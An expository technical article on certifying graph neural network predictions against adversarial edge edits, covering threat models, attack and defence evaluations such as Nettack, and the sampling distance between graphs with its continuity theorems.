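# Robustness of graph neural network outputs to edge changes: continuity in sampling distance and certified bounds

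## What a guarantee against edge changes says

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of items (the nodes) and links between pairs of them (the edges). Researchers use these models to sort scientific papers by topic from their citations, to predict the properties of molecules, and to detect fraud or fake news on social platforms. The edges carry much of the information, and some of them may be wrong. Fraudsters create fake connections to disguise themselves. Edges can also be wrong by accident. Günnemann points out in *Graph Neural Networks* that attempts to reconstruct which genes interact often produce graphs with spurious edges.

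A few wrong edges can change the model's answer. A guarantee against edge changes is a proof that changes within stated limits cannot alter the answer, or can move the output only by a stated amount. How useful such a proof is depends on the limits, so most of the terms below specify them.

### Graphs and message passing

A graph has nodes numbered 1 to $n$. Its adjacency matrix $A$ is an $n \times n$ table with $A_{uv} = 1$ if an edge joins $u$ and $v$, and $A_{uv} = 0$ otherwise. In an undirected graph the table is symmetric, so every edge appears in it twice. The set of neighbours of a node $v$ is $N(v)$, and the degree $d_v$ is the number of nodes in that set. Each node also has a list of numbers $x_v$, called its features. For a paper in a citation network, these might record which words occur in the abstract.

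Most graph neural networks are message-passing networks. They start from $h_v^{(0)} = x_v$ and update every node's vector layer by layer, using the vectors of its neighbours. In the form that Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, use, one layer computes

$$h_v^{(\ell+1)} = \sigma\left(W_1 h_v^{(\ell)} + W_2\, m_v^{(\ell)} + b\right).$$

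Training sets the matrices $W_1$, $W_2$ and the vector $b$. The function $\sigma$ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The vector $m_v$ collects the neighbours' vectors, either by sum or by mean:

$$m_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u \qquad\text{or}\qquad m_v = \frac{1}{d_v}\sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u .$$

In matrix terms the sum multiplies the table of node vectors by $A$, and the mean multiplies it by $D^{-1}A$, where $D$ has the degrees on its diagonal; Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, lists both among the standard ways to turn a graph into a matrix. The graph convolutional network, or GCN, the model that most robustness papers test, uses a third rule. It counts each node as its own neighbour and divides by the degrees at both ends of the edge:

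$$h_v^{(\ell+1)} = \sigma\left(W \sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{h_u^{(\ell)}}{\sqrt{(d_v+1)(d_u+1)}}\right).$$

The choice of aggregation determines how a new edge at $v$ affects the message $m_v$. Under the sum, the edge adds one vector to $m_v$ and leaves the other terms unchanged. Under the mean, it also reduces the weight of every existing neighbour. In a GCN, it changes the degrees of both endpoints, and so the weight of every other edge that touches either of them. The new edge's own weight in a GCN also depends on the new neighbour's degree. If $v$ has four neighbours including the new one, the weight is $1/\sqrt{5 \cdot 2} \approx 0.32$ for a new neighbour of degree 1 and $1/\sqrt{5 \cdot 50} \approx 0.06$, a fifth as much, for one of degree 49.

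After $L$ layers, a node's vector depends on everything within $L$ steps of it, so in a two-layer network, changing an edge between two other nodes can alter the prediction for $v$.

In node classification, the last layer gives each node a score for every class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. In graph classification, the model gives the whole graph one label. *Brain-Aware Readout Layers in GNNs* (2024) is a medical example, on the early detection of Alzheimer's disease. Graph classification needs a readout, a step that combines all the node vectors into one, and the usual readouts are again the sum $\sum_v h_v$ and the mean $\frac{1}{n}\sum_v h_v$. If a changed edge shifts $k$ node vectors by at most $c$ each, the sum moves by up to $kc$ and the mean by up to $kc/n$, which is much smaller on a large graph.

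The margin of a prediction is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. (Papers on attacks often use the score of the *true* class instead of the predicted class, which makes the margin negative for a misclassified node.) A large margin suggests that a prediction is robust to edge changes but does not guarantee it, because how quickly edge changes can reduce the margin depends on the network and on the neighbourhood.

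### Edits, budgets and the robustness radius

An edge edit adds one absent edge or deletes one present edge. Replacing an edge therefore counts as two edits.

A guarantee also needs a threat model, which defines the edits it covers. Lu and colleagues define theirs using a set $F$ of "fragile" edges, a global budget $\Delta$ and a local budget $\delta$. A changed graph is admissible if it differs from the original only in $F$, in at most $\Delta$ edges overall, and in at most $\delta$ edges leading into any one node. Setting $F$ to the existing edges limits the attacker to deletions, while setting it to all pairs of distinct nodes also allows additions. The threat model must also specify when the attack happens. Unless stated otherwise, the edits here are made after training, to the graph that the trained model receives. Edits to the training data require other methods, which a later section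 covers.

Günnemann writes the budget as the number of changed entries in the adjacency matrix. An undirected edge takes up two entries, so a budget of ten, read literally, allows only five edge changes. Two papers with "a budget of 10" may therefore not be comparable.

The robustness radius of a prediction is the largest number of edits that cannot change it, whichever edits are chosen from those the threat model allows. Each radius applies to one prediction of one model on one graph, and it can differ under another threat model.

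Checking every possible set of edits for a harmful one is feasible only on tiny graphs. Cora-ML, a citation network often used for tests, has 2,810 nodes and almost 4 million pairs of nodes that an edit could join or separate. Two edits already allow about 7.8 trillion combinations. Better search methods help, but Lu and colleagues note that deciding whether a harmful set of edits exists is NP-complete even for a fixed neural network, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

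In practice, people bound the radius from two sides. An attack searches for harmful edits, and if it changes the prediction with $k$ edits, the radius is at most $k-1$. A certificate is a proof that no admissible set of up to $k$ edits changes the prediction. This $k$ is the certified radius, and the true radius is at least that large. Failure on either side is inconclusive, because an attack may miss harmful edits and a certification method may be too crude to confirm robustness that exists. Günnemann therefore distinguishes three possible verdicts for a given budget: robust, not robust, and unknown. An unknown verdict reflects the weakness of the attack and the certificate, and gives little information about the network.

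### A worked example

In this example, a node $v$ has five neighbours, four with the value $+1$ and one with the value $-1$. The model adds up the neighbours' values and assigns $v$ to the class "plus" if the sum is positive and to "minus" if it is negative. Here the sum is 3. The score for "plus" is the sum and the score for "minus" is always 0, so the margin between them is also 3. The attacker can add or delete any edge, and the graph has many other nodes with the value $-1$.

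The attacker has two useful edits, deleting an edge to a $+1$ neighbour and adding an edge to a $-1$ node. Either lowers the sum by exactly 1, and no single edit lowers it by more. Swapping a $+1$ neighbour for a $-1$ neighbour lowers it by 2 but takes two edits. Three edits bring the sum to 0, and a fourth brings it to $-1$. The robustness radius is therefore 3 if a tie keeps the original class and 2 if a tie goes to the other class. Lu and colleagues count a tie as robust, whereas Günnemann requires the margin to stay strictly positive.

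If the threat model allows only deletions, the radius is still 3, because removing all four positive neighbours leaves a sum of $-1$. If it allows at most two edits at any one node, the sum never drops below 1, so the class never flips, however large the global budget is.

Replacing the sum with the mean doesn't change the sign of the score, so the radius stays the same. However, two edits that each lower the sum by 1 now have different effects. The mean starts at $3/5 = 0.6$. Deleting a $+1$ neighbour lowers it to $2/4 = 0.5$, while adding a $-1$ neighbour lowers it to $2/6 \approx 0.33$.

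In the sum example, an analyst who does not know the true radius might prove only that one edit changes the sum by at most 2, which is correct but crude. After $k$ edits the sum is then at least $3 - 2k$, which is 1 for one edit and $-1$ for two, so the certified radius is 1. A colleague might run an attack whose first edit has no effect, because it changes an edge between two other nodes, and whose next four edits flip the class. The attack uses five edits in total, which shows that the radius is at most 4.

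| Edits allowed | Lowest reachable sum | True state | What the analyst and the colleague know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | class holds | class holds |
| 2 | 1 | class holds | unknown |
| 3 | 0 | class holds (tie) | unknown |
| 4 | −1 | class can flip | unknown |
| 5 | −2 | class can flip | class can flip |

The certificate of 1 is not evidence that two edits would do harm, nor is the attack with five edits evidence that four would be safe. The actual radius is 3, so reporting the certified radius understates robustness, which errs on the safe side, while reporting "our attack needed five edits" as a measure of robustness overstates it. Using the sharper bound of 1 per edit raises the certificate to 3, and removing the wasted edit lets the attack succeed with 4, which closes the gap.

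### What attacks have shown

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first study of such attacks on graph neural networks. It introduced Nettack, which picks changes one at a time by their effect on a simplified stand-in for the model and rejects those that would visibly distort the graph's degree distribution. The attack was tested on Cora-ML, with 40 target nodes in each of five runs. For each target, the total number of changes to edges and word features could be at most the target's number of neighbours plus two. When a GCN was retrained on the altered data, the share of targets it classified correctly fell from 0.90 to 0.01. Randomly connecting targets to nodes of other classes lowered it to 0.61.

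That budget allowed five changes for a paper with three citation links, enough in number to cut every link and add two new ones, so the figure does not show that radii are tiny. A later experiment in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing it. It reran seven attacks against already trained models, with a budget of one edge change and only correctly classified nodes as targets. The best attack on a GCN changed the predicted class of 32% of the targets on the Cora citation network, 35% on CiteSeer and 36% on PubMed, so those nodes have a robustness radius of 0.

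The percentages depend on which nodes are targeted, so they don't describe the graph as a whole. Ngo and colleagues argue that the 2018 selection method (ten nodes with the largest margins, ten with the smallest, twenty at random) may leave out nodes with many neighbours, which are harder to flip. They added a group of high-degree nodes, and undefended models misclassified only 5% to 28% of that group. This fits the worked example, where a node with more agreeing neighbours needs more edits before the sum changes sign.

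A failed attack is weak evidence that a node is robust. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) compares two attacks on individual nodes of Cora-ML, each allowed up to ten edits. PRBCD, until then the leading attack, failed on 16 nodes, and the new method failed on 2. At least 14 of the 16 nodes were therefore not robust, and the experiment does not show whether the remaining 2 are. PRBCD relies on gradients, which estimate the effect of each edge separately, but two edits together can have the opposite effect from what the separate estimates suggest. The new method tests combinations directly by keeping a population of candidate edit lists, recombining the best ones and mutating them. PRBCD did better when only one edit was allowed, where combinations do not arise.

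### Why defences kept failing

After 2018 researchers proposed dozens of defences, which are changes to the graph, the training or the architecture intended to make a model harder to fool. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) sorted 49 of them by type and chose seven before running any experiment. Virtually all the original papers had used attacks that ignored the defence, typically by computing harmful edits against an ordinary GCN and then feeding the altered graph to the defended model. Mujkanovic and colleagues wrote a separate attack for each defence, using full knowledge of how it worked. Robustness, measured as the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, was on average 40% lower than in the usual tests. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN.

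Two of the cases show how an attacker can get around a known defense. Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features before the network runs, because known attacks tend to link such nodes. An attacker who knows this can consider only edges that will pass the filter. A first working version of that attack took about half an hour to devise. SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a coarser approximation that happens to suppress the kind of edge Nettack tends to add. The attack on SVD-GCN looks for edges that survive the approximation, and it took three days to devise. On Cora-ML, it reduced accuracy to below 24% with changes amounting to 2% of the edges.

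The underlying error is more in the reasoning than in the engineering. A threat model contains an enormous number of graphs, but a test against known attacks examines only a handful of them, and these defences were designed around the same handful. Good results on that handful provide almost no evidence about the other graphs, which the next attacker will search.

*GPromptShield* (2026) still diagnoses the same problem and points to work that trains a detector on artificially generated adversarial edges, so that no human has to name the telltale property. Such a detector may well be harder to evade, but an attacker can study it too. *RGDM* (2026) reports gains against attackers who know the defence, but it limits the claim to the attacks tested at one fixed budget and expressly does not present it as a certification. Tests of this kind cannot support a much stronger claim.

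A certificate shows that a prediction stays the same when edges change, but not that the prediction was right to begin with or that the correct answer is still the same after the edit. A model that ignores the graph is unaffected by any change in it, so a certificate for that model would be valid but useless. In the experiments of Ngo and colleagues, a defence called GNNGuard had a misclassification rate of exactly zero on the Chameleon dataset under every attack, because it had deleted all the edges.

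### Two routes to a guarantee

One way to get a real guarantee is to take a single prediction and compute. Write $c^*$ for the predicted class, $z_c(G)$ for the score of class $c$ on the graph $G$, and $\mathcal{Q}(G)$ for the set of admissible changed graphs. The quantity of interest is the worst-case margin against each other class $c$:

$$\min_{G' \in \mathcal{Q}(G)} \left[ z_{c^*}(G') - z_c(G') \right].$$

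If this minimum is positive for every $c \neq c^*$, no admissible set of edits changes the prediction. The exact minimum is usually too hard to compute, so the common approach is to compute a lower bound. A positive bound certifies the prediction, while a negative one leaves the question open. Exact search is possible for small networks, and *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) and Lu and colleagues both use it. Another option is to change the model so that it adds random noise to the edges and takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the graph, which allows a certificate to be computed from the votes.

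The other route goes through continuity, and it is more general. Choose a distance $d$ between graphs and prove, once and for all, that the network's scores obey

$$|z_c(G) - z_c(G')| \le L \cdot d(G, G')$$

for every pair of graphs. The number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant. Such a proof needs building blocks that are well behaved in the same sense, and *Generalization, Expressivity, and Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Attributed Graphs* (2024), for one, assumes exactly this of the update and readout functions. Since the top score can fall by $L \cdot d$ while a rival rises by as much, the prediction is safe as long as $2L \cdot d(G,G')$ is smaller than the margin. To turn this into a number of edits one more fact is necessary, namely how far an edit can move a graph in the chosen distance. If each edit moves it by at most $\varepsilon$, then $k$ edits are harmless whenever $k < \text{margin}/(2L\varepsilon)$.

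The analyst's crude certificate in the worked example was of this second type. It multiplied a worst-case change per edit by the number of edits, regardless of which neighbours $v$ had. Ignoring such details lets one proof cover every input, but it can also make the bound too loose to be useful. If $L$ or $\varepsilon$ is too large, the permitted $k$ drops below 1 and the guarantee, though true, covers no edits. Its usefulness therefore depends heavily on the choice of distance. The sampling distance compares two graphs by small random pieces drawn from each, which are close to the information available to a message-passing network with few layers.

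## The sampling distance between graphs

*Learning on Random Balls is Sufficient for Estimating (Some) Graph Parameters* (Maehara and NT, 2021) introduced the sampling distance while studying what a graph neural network can learn about a graph too large to read in full. The paper's answer also has a consequence for robustness. If a network receives only a small random piece of the graph, an edge edit can affect the output only when it changes that piece, and many edits to a large graph rarely do.

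### Random balls and r-profiles

The construction allows an algorithm three kinds of query: sampling a node uniformly at random, sampling a uniformly random neighbour of a node already obtained, and checking whether two nodes already obtained are adjacent. The algorithm cannot query the number of nodes in the graph or the number of neighbours of a node.

To build a random ball of radius $r$ with $b$ neighbours per node, the algorithm draws one random node, the root. It then draws $b$ random neighbours of the root, $b$ random neighbours of each of those, and so on for $r$ rounds. The draws are with replacement, so the same node can be drawn several times. Finally, the algorithm keeps all the edges among the collected nodes, including edges that the draws did not follow. If the root has no neighbours, the ball is just the root. The ball has at most $1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^r$ nodes, however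 large the graph is.

The $r$-profile $z_r(G)$ of a graph $G$ is the probability distribution of a small random graph sampled from $G$. To sample it, we draw $r$ balls of radius $r$ with $r$ neighbours per node, pool their nodes, and take all edges of $G$ that have both ends in the pool. The sampled graph is considered up to relabelling, but its $r$ roots stay marked. The pool has at most 2 nodes for $r=1$, 14 for $r=2$ and 120 for $r=3$.

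Two graphs are close if their profiles have similar distributions. The comparison uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, which also equals half the sum of the differences over all outcomes:

$$d_{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_x |p(x)-q(x)| .$$

The sampling distance adds these up over all $r$, with weights that halve each time:

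$$d(G,H) = \sum_{r=1}^{\infty} 2^{-r}\, d_{TV}\big(z_r(G), z_r(H)\big).$$

The sampling distance lies between 0 and 1 and is defined for any two graphs, even if they have different numbers of nodes. All levels beyond $R$ together contribute at most $2^{-R}$, so small pieces of the graphs count most.

The weights are a convention. Lovász (2009) used the same weights in an earlier sampling distance in *Very large graphs* and called them "quite arbitrary", since their only purpose is to make the sum converge. Other weights would give different distances, and therefore different Lipschitz constants for the same network, but they would not change which quantities are uniformly continuous, the property the main theorem concerns.

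### One distance computed exactly

Let $G$ be the graph with one edge and two isolated nodes, which Maehara and NT use to illustrate the profile. Let $H$ be the graph with two disjoint edges. Both graphs have four nodes.

For $r=1$ there is one ball. In $G$, the ball is a single node half the time, when the root is isolated, and an edge otherwise. In $H$, the ball is always an edge. The total variation distance is $\tfrac12(|\tfrac12-0|+|\tfrac12-1|) = \tfrac12$.

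For general $r$ there are $r$ independent roots. Since $H$ has no isolated nodes and $G$ has only one edge, the two graphs share only the outcomes in which all $r$ roots lie on one edge. These outcomes have total probability $2^{-r}$ in $G$ and $2 \cdot 2^{-r}$ in $H$, which has two edges. Given such an outcome, the roots are distributed over the two ends of the edge in the same way in both graphs. The distributions therefore overlap by $2^{-r}$, and the total variation distance is $1-2^{-r}$.

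| $r$ | Weight | Total variation distance | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.188 | 0.438 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 7/8 | 0.109 | 0.547 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 15/16 | 0.059 | 0.605 |

The full sum is

$$d(G,H) = \sum_{r\ge1} 2^{-r}(1-2^{-r}) = 1 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac23 .$$

$G$ and $H$ differ by one edge edit, so on four nodes a single edit can produce two thirds of the greatest possible distance. This example can be calculated by hand, but at $r=3$ a profile is already a distribution over graphs with up to 120 nodes. There are far too many such graphs to list, so in practice people bound the sampling distance instead of computing it.

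### Where the distance comes from

The idea of describing a graph by the neighborhood of a random node goes back to Benjamini and Schramm, in *Recurrence of Distributional Limits of Finite Planar Graphs*. They choose a root uniformly at random and look at everything within $r$ steps of it. A sequence of graphs converges if, for every $r$, the probability of each possible neighborhood converges. *Planar maps, random walks and circle packing* (2018) gives some simple examples. Paths of growing length converge to the infinite line, and square grids of growing size converge to the infinite grid. But binary trees of growing height do not converge to the infinite binary tree. About half the nodes of a binary tree are leaves, so a random root is usually near the bottom, and the limit looks like a tree viewed from near its leaves.

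This notion works best when all degrees stay below a fixed bound. There are then finitely many views of each radius, and every sequence of graphs has a convergent subsequence. An algorithm can also estimate how common each view is from a number of samples that doesn't depend on the graph's size. *Learning Very Large Graphs with Unknown Vertex Distributions* (2019) traces this idea to Goldreich and Ron. Lovász defined sampling distances for both dense and sparse graphs. For dense graphs, he compares the edges among $k$ random nodes. In a large sparse graph, those nodes almost certainly have no edges between them, so for bounded degrees he compares neighbourhoods instead.

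Social networks and the web have no useful bound on degrees. Much of a social network can lie within two steps of a popular account, and without a bound there are infinitely many possible views even at radius 1. Maehara and NT therefore sample neighbours instead of listing them. This keeps every piece small, but a few random neighbours look much the same whether a node has a thousand neighbours or a million. Maehara and NT adapted the random-neighbour query from *Testable Properties in General Graphs and Random Order Streaming* (Czumaj, Fichtenberger and colleagues, 2019) and added the adjacency query, which also makes the distance sensitive to how dense a graph is.

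Because this local view misses some global structure, two graphs can be close in sampling distance and still differ in many edges. Lovász's example uses expanders, which are sparse graphs that cannot be split into two large parts without cutting many edges. It compares an expander, in which every node has three neighbours and all cycles are long, with two disjoint copies of itself. From a random node, both look like the same tree. Their sampling distance tends to 0 as the graphs grow, but turning one into the other would take many edits.

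Stronger metrics detect the split. Local-global convergence compares the distributions of coloured neighbourhoods produced by every possible colouring of the nodes. The two disjoint copies can be coloured half red and half blue so that no node has a neighbour of the other colour, while no colouring of an expander comes close to this. According to Szegedy (2026), in *Star Observations in Bounded-Degree Graphs*, these metrics also capture the largest share of nodes with no edges among them and how many edges a cut must cross. Szegedy proved that for bounded degrees one can recover all of this from much smaller observations, each a coloured root with two random neighbours. Because this observation doesn't grow with the maximum degree, the definition extends to graphs with hubs.

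For robustness, the weaker distance is often the better choice. A message-passing network with few layers and a mean readout also gives the same output for the expander and for its two copies, so a metric that separates them would measure a difference that does not affect the output.

### A network that sees only the sample

Maehara and NT built a network to match the distance. It draws $k$ random balls, pools them, and splits the pooled graph into its connected components $C_1, C_2, \dots$. An inner graph neural network $f$ turns each component into a vector, and an ordinary neural network $g$ maps the sum of these vectors to the output:

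$$\text{output} = g\Big(\sum_j f(C_j)\Big).$$

The model does not use the rest of the graph during training or inference. The running time depends on $k$, $b$ and $r$ but not on the size of the graph. If $f$ is a simple message-passing network, the model generalises the mini-batch version of GraphSAGE, a widely used network that samples neighbours to save computation.

The output depends on the random draw, so two similar graphs can be guaranteed to produce similar outputs only with high probability. For predictions about a single node $v$, the model adds one more ball, rooted at $v$, to every sample, so the effect of edits close to $v$ does not shrink in a large graph the way the effect of edits elsewhere does.

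### Estimable quantities are the uniformly continuous ones

A graph quantity $p$ assigns a number to every graph, and relabelling the nodes does not change that number. Maehara and NT call $p$ estimable if for every tolerance $\epsilon > 0$ there is a number $N$ and a randomised algorithm that makes at most $N$ queries and returns a value within $\epsilon$ of $p(G)$ with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The same $N$ must work for all graphs, whatever their size.

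The quantity is uniformly continuous if for every $\epsilon$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that $d(G,H) \le \delta$ implies $|p(G)-p(H)| < \epsilon$, again for all graphs at once. Their central theorem states that the two properties are equivalent. A companion result says that the random-ball network can estimate every estimable quantity, provided that $f$ can represent any function on graphs of bounded size. (Ordinary message-passing networks cannot, since they fail to tell some pairs of graphs apart. With such an $f$, the result covers the estimable quantities that ignore the same differences.)

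*From estimable to continuous.* Suppose an algorithm estimates $p$ with $N$ queries. It visits at most $N$ nodes, all reached by short random walks from random roots, so $N$ random balls of radius $N$ are enough to simulate it. Averaging over all possible simulations gives an estimate that depends only on the shapes of the sampled balls, that is, on the r-profile for some fixed $r$.

Now suppose $d(G,H) \le 2^{-r}\epsilon$. The level-$r$ term of the distance is then at most $2^{-r}\epsilon$, so the total variation distance between the two $r$-profiles is at most $\epsilon$. By a standard result on coupling, we can draw the two samples jointly, each with its correct distribution, so that they differ with probability at most $\epsilon$. When the samples coincide, the algorithm returns the same number for both graphs. With probability at least $1-3\epsilon$, the samples coincide and this number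 is within $\epsilon$ of both $p(G)$ and $p(H)$, so $p(G)$ and $p(H)$ differ by less than $2\epsilon$. Since $p(G)$ and $p(H)$ are fixed numbers, this bound holds with certainty if $3\epsilon < 1$.

To show that $p$ is estimable if it is continuous, Maehara and NT first prove that for any $\delta$ there is a finite list of graphs such that every graph, of any size, is within $\delta/2$ of one on the list. Such a list exists because levels beyond some $r$ contribute almost nothing to the distance. The first $r$ levels are probability distributions over finitely many small graphs, so finitely many distributions come close to all the others. The algorithm samples enough balls to estimate the profiles of $G$, finds the nearest graph on the list, and returns the value of $p$ for that graph.

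Nobody would run this algorithm. The bound on the length of the list is

$$2^{2^{(\log 1/\delta)^{O(\log 1/\delta)}}},$$

and the proof doesn't identify the graphs. *The Local Structure of Bounded Degree Graphs* (2020) makes the same point about the older version of the argument, for graphs of bounded degree: it bounds how many graphs the list needs, but not how many nodes they have. In that setting no computable bound on their size exists, as *The ineffectiveness of the regularity lemma for bounded degree graphs* (2025) shows.

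The first direction is therefore the useful one for finding a numerical $\delta$. An explicit estimator that uses the r-profile gives $\delta = 2^{-r}\epsilon$, which tends to be small. With $r = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\delta$ is about 0.003.

### Which quantities are continuous

Triangle density is the probability that three random nodes are all adjacent to each other. To estimate it, draw three nodes, make three adjacency queries, and repeat. By Chebyshev's inequality, 250 triples are enough to get within 0.1 with probability at least 0.9, on a graph of any size. Continuity is just as direct. Whether the three roots form a triangle is an event in the 3-profile, so the densities of two graphs differ by at most the total variation distance at level 3, which is at most $8\,d(G,H)$. Triangle density thus has a Lipschitz constant of 8. (The paper's own proof has the factor upside down, with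 $\delta = 8\epsilon$ where it needs $\epsilon/8$.)

This guarantee is nearly vacuous on large sparse graphs. If a graph has 10,000 nodes and none has more than 10 neighbours, its triangle density is at most one in a million, so a model that always outputs 0 does just as well.

The local clustering coefficient is more informative there. For a node, it is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are adjacent, and for a graph, it can be averaged over all nodes. An algorithm can estimate this average by repeatedly drawing a random node and two of its neighbours and checking whether the two are adjacent. This takes a fixed number of queries for a given tolerance, so the coefficient is estimable and hence uniformly continuous.

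Every estimable quantity is bounded. For the $\delta$ that belongs to $\epsilon = 1$, each graph's value is within 1 of the value for some graph on the finite list. That rules out the number of nodes, the maximum degree and the average degree, all of which can be arbitrarily large. Examples show what goes wrong:

- **Number of nodes.** Compare a graph of 1,000 nodes and no edges with one of 2,000 nodes and no edges. The samples look different only if two roots coincide. The sampling distance is at most 0.002, while the node counts differ by 1,000.
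- **Average degree.** Take a million isolated nodes and connect 1,000 of them to each other in every possible way, which takes 499,500 edge edits. The average degree rises from 0 to almost 1. A random root lands among the 1,000 nodes once in a thousand draws, so here too the distance is at most 0.002.

Connectivity is bounded, since it is either 0 or 1, but it isn't continuous either. Adding one edge between two cliques (groups in which every node is adjacent to every other) of a million nodes each turns a disconnected graph into a connected one. A sample can reveal the new edge only if it includes one of the edge's two endpoints, and a sample of $m$ nodes does so with probability at most $m/10^6$. Adding up these bounds for the first six levels, and using the maximum for all the others, gives a distance of at most 0.022. As the cliques grow, the distance tends to 0, but connectivity still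 changes by 1.

A single edge can decide whether a graph is connected, so no model that answers this question correctly can be robust to that edge. The sampling distance doesn't cause this problem. Lovász argues that connectivity is a poor question to ask about a network like the internet, because a faulty router somewhere always cuts off a few users. A better question is whether the network falls into two *large* parts, perhaps with a few edges between them. But the expander example shows that the sampling distance doesn't capture that either.

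### Which ordinary networks the theorem covers

Most networks in practice use input from every neighbour of every node. The theorem applies to such a network only if its output is estimable, and the outputs of several standard designs are not.

The simplest case is a sum readout, which returns the number of nodes if every node vector is 1. Switching to a mean readout doesn't help if the layers still sum over neighbours, because one such layer followed by the mean can compute the average degree.

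In *Constant Time Graph Neural Networks*, Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2019) determined for several designs whether a fixed number of queries can approximate a single node's vector. A fixed number is enough for networks that average over neighbours, as long as the features and weights are bounded and the layers are continuous. The same holds for graph attention networks, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour. For two layers, the number of queries grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^4$. Averaging such estimates over random nodes approximates a mean readout. A network with mean aggregation and a mean readout is therefore estimable, and by the theorem of Maehara and NT its output is uniformly continuous in the sampling distance.

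Sato and colleagues also proved that for some designs, no algorithm with a fixed number of queries works. One such design takes the maximum over neighbours, so a single unusual neighbour among a million can determine the result. Another is the original GraphSAGE, which rescales every node vector to length 1, which can magnify tiny differences.

The GCN is a third architecture whose output can't be approximated from a fixed-size sample of neighbours, unless the ratio between any two degrees stays below a fixed bound. It weights neighbour $u$ of node $v$ by $1/\sqrt{(d_v+1)(d_u+1)}$, where $d$ is degree, so neighbours with low degree count for more. Suppose a node has 9,999 neighbours, of which 100 have no other neighbour and the rest have degree 9,999. Each of the 100 gets a weight of about 0.007, and each of the others gets 0.0001. One percent of the neighbours therefore carries about 42%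 of the total weight, and a small random sample will usually miss them. In experiments on random graphs with a few large hubs, Sato and colleagues increased the graph's size in proportion to the square of the number of sampled neighbours. The GCN's error kept rising, while the errors for mean aggregation and attention fell. On random graphs with fairly even degrees, the GCN's error fell too.

*A Local Graph Limits Perspective on Sampling-Based GNNs* (Alimohammadi, Ruiz and Saberi, 2023) uses Benjamini–Schramm limits to show that training on small sampled subgraphs gives nearly the same parameters as training on the whole graph, including for GCNs. This doesn't contradict the result of Sato and colleagues, because it applies only to graphs far enough along a sequence that converges to a limit, whereas Sato and colleagues ask for one number of queries that works for every graph. A robustness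 guarantee must also hold for every graph, because an attacker need not choose one from the convergent sequence.

Dense graphs cause problems even without hubs. In *On Local Limits of Sparse Random Graphs*, Pluska and Malhotra (2025) study networks that use all neighbours. They show that on random graphs whose average degree keeps growing, the error measured on one large graph need not approach the true error. Their example is a classifier for whether a node's degree is odd or even. Adding or removing an edge flips the answer at both ends, and the answer cannot be determined from a small sample of neighbours.

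### Results on partly observed graphs

Maehara and NT tested the random-ball network on three collections of social graphs, with a message-passing network as $f$. COLLAB has 5,000 graphs averaging 75 nodes, and the two Reddit sets have 2,000 and 5,000 graphs averaging 430 and 509 nodes, respectively. The network drew three balls per graph, using five neighbours per node and a radius of 2 for COLLAB and 3 for Reddit. It used only these samples in both training and testing. They compared it with GIN, a message-passing network that sums over neighbours and takes the whole graph as input.

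| Data set | Classes | Share of edges seen | Accuracy, random-ball network | Accuracy, GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLAB | 3 | 58% | 80.3% | 80.2% |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 2 | 37% | 79.0% | 92.4% |
| REDDIT-MULTI5K | 5 | 24% | 44.0% | 57.5% |

On COLLAB, the missing 42% of edges made no difference. Maehara and NT describe the Reddit results as quite similar to those of models that see the whole graph, and conclude that the true labels vary smoothly in the sampling distance. The results don't support this conclusion well, because the random-ball network lost more than 13 points on each Reddit set and scored below all three older methods in the same comparison.

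A further problem is the input feature vector for each node, which encoded the node's degree and had 367 possible positions for COLLAB and 566 and 734 for the Reddit sets. Three balls contain at most 93 nodes on COLLAB and 468 on Reddit, so this encoding must have come from the complete graphs. If the features also gave each node's degree in the complete graph, the network had information that the three permitted queries cannot provide, and the accuracies are weaker evidence about the theorem.

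A second experiment tested the theory's prediction that estimable quantities should carry over from small graphs to large ones. The network trained on the smaller half of each collection, then sorted the larger graphs into five bands by either global clustering coefficient, which Maehara and NT count as estimable, or maximum degree, which is not. Its accuracy on the three sets was 23.7%, 33.7% and 40.0% for clustering, and 16.1%, 43.4% and 39.8% for maximum degree. Only COLLAB shows the expected advantage. The choice of target may partly explain this. If "global" means the average of the local coefficients, the quantity is estimable, but under the other common definition, the share of connected triples that close into triangles, it is not, because a small clique can dominate the result.

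Both experiments measure how much accuracy a network retains when given only part of a graph, and neither changed any edges. The results are therefore evidence about how smooth the labels are, and only indirectly about robustness. Assessing robustness requires knowing how far a given number of edge edits can move a graph in the sampling distance.

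## How far edge changes move a graph in sampling distance

Uniform continuity gives a safe distance for every tolerance, but the number of edge changes that stay within that distance depends on the graph and on which edges change. For an estimator that uses the 5-profile and must stay within 0.1, the safe distance was about 0.003. Changing one edge moved the four-node example graph by two thirds, while changing one edge between two cliques of a million nodes moved that graph by at most 0.022.

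Maehara and NT give a bound for edges added at random. When an attacker chooses the edges, how far the graph moves depends on whether it has hubs, which are nodes with very many neighbours. A single edge can move a graph with hubs by a third in sampling distance, however large the graph is. If there are no hubs, each edge affects a limited number of nodes, and counting those nodes gives a usable certificate.

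### Edges added at random

Proposition 9 of Maehara and NT concerns a graph $G$ with $n$ nodes and a graph $G'$ obtained by adding $\delta n$ edges with random endpoints, where $0 < \delta < 1$. It states that

$$d(G,G') = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\log(1/\delta)}\right).$$

The bound depends only on the number of new edges per node, so the size of the graph drops out.

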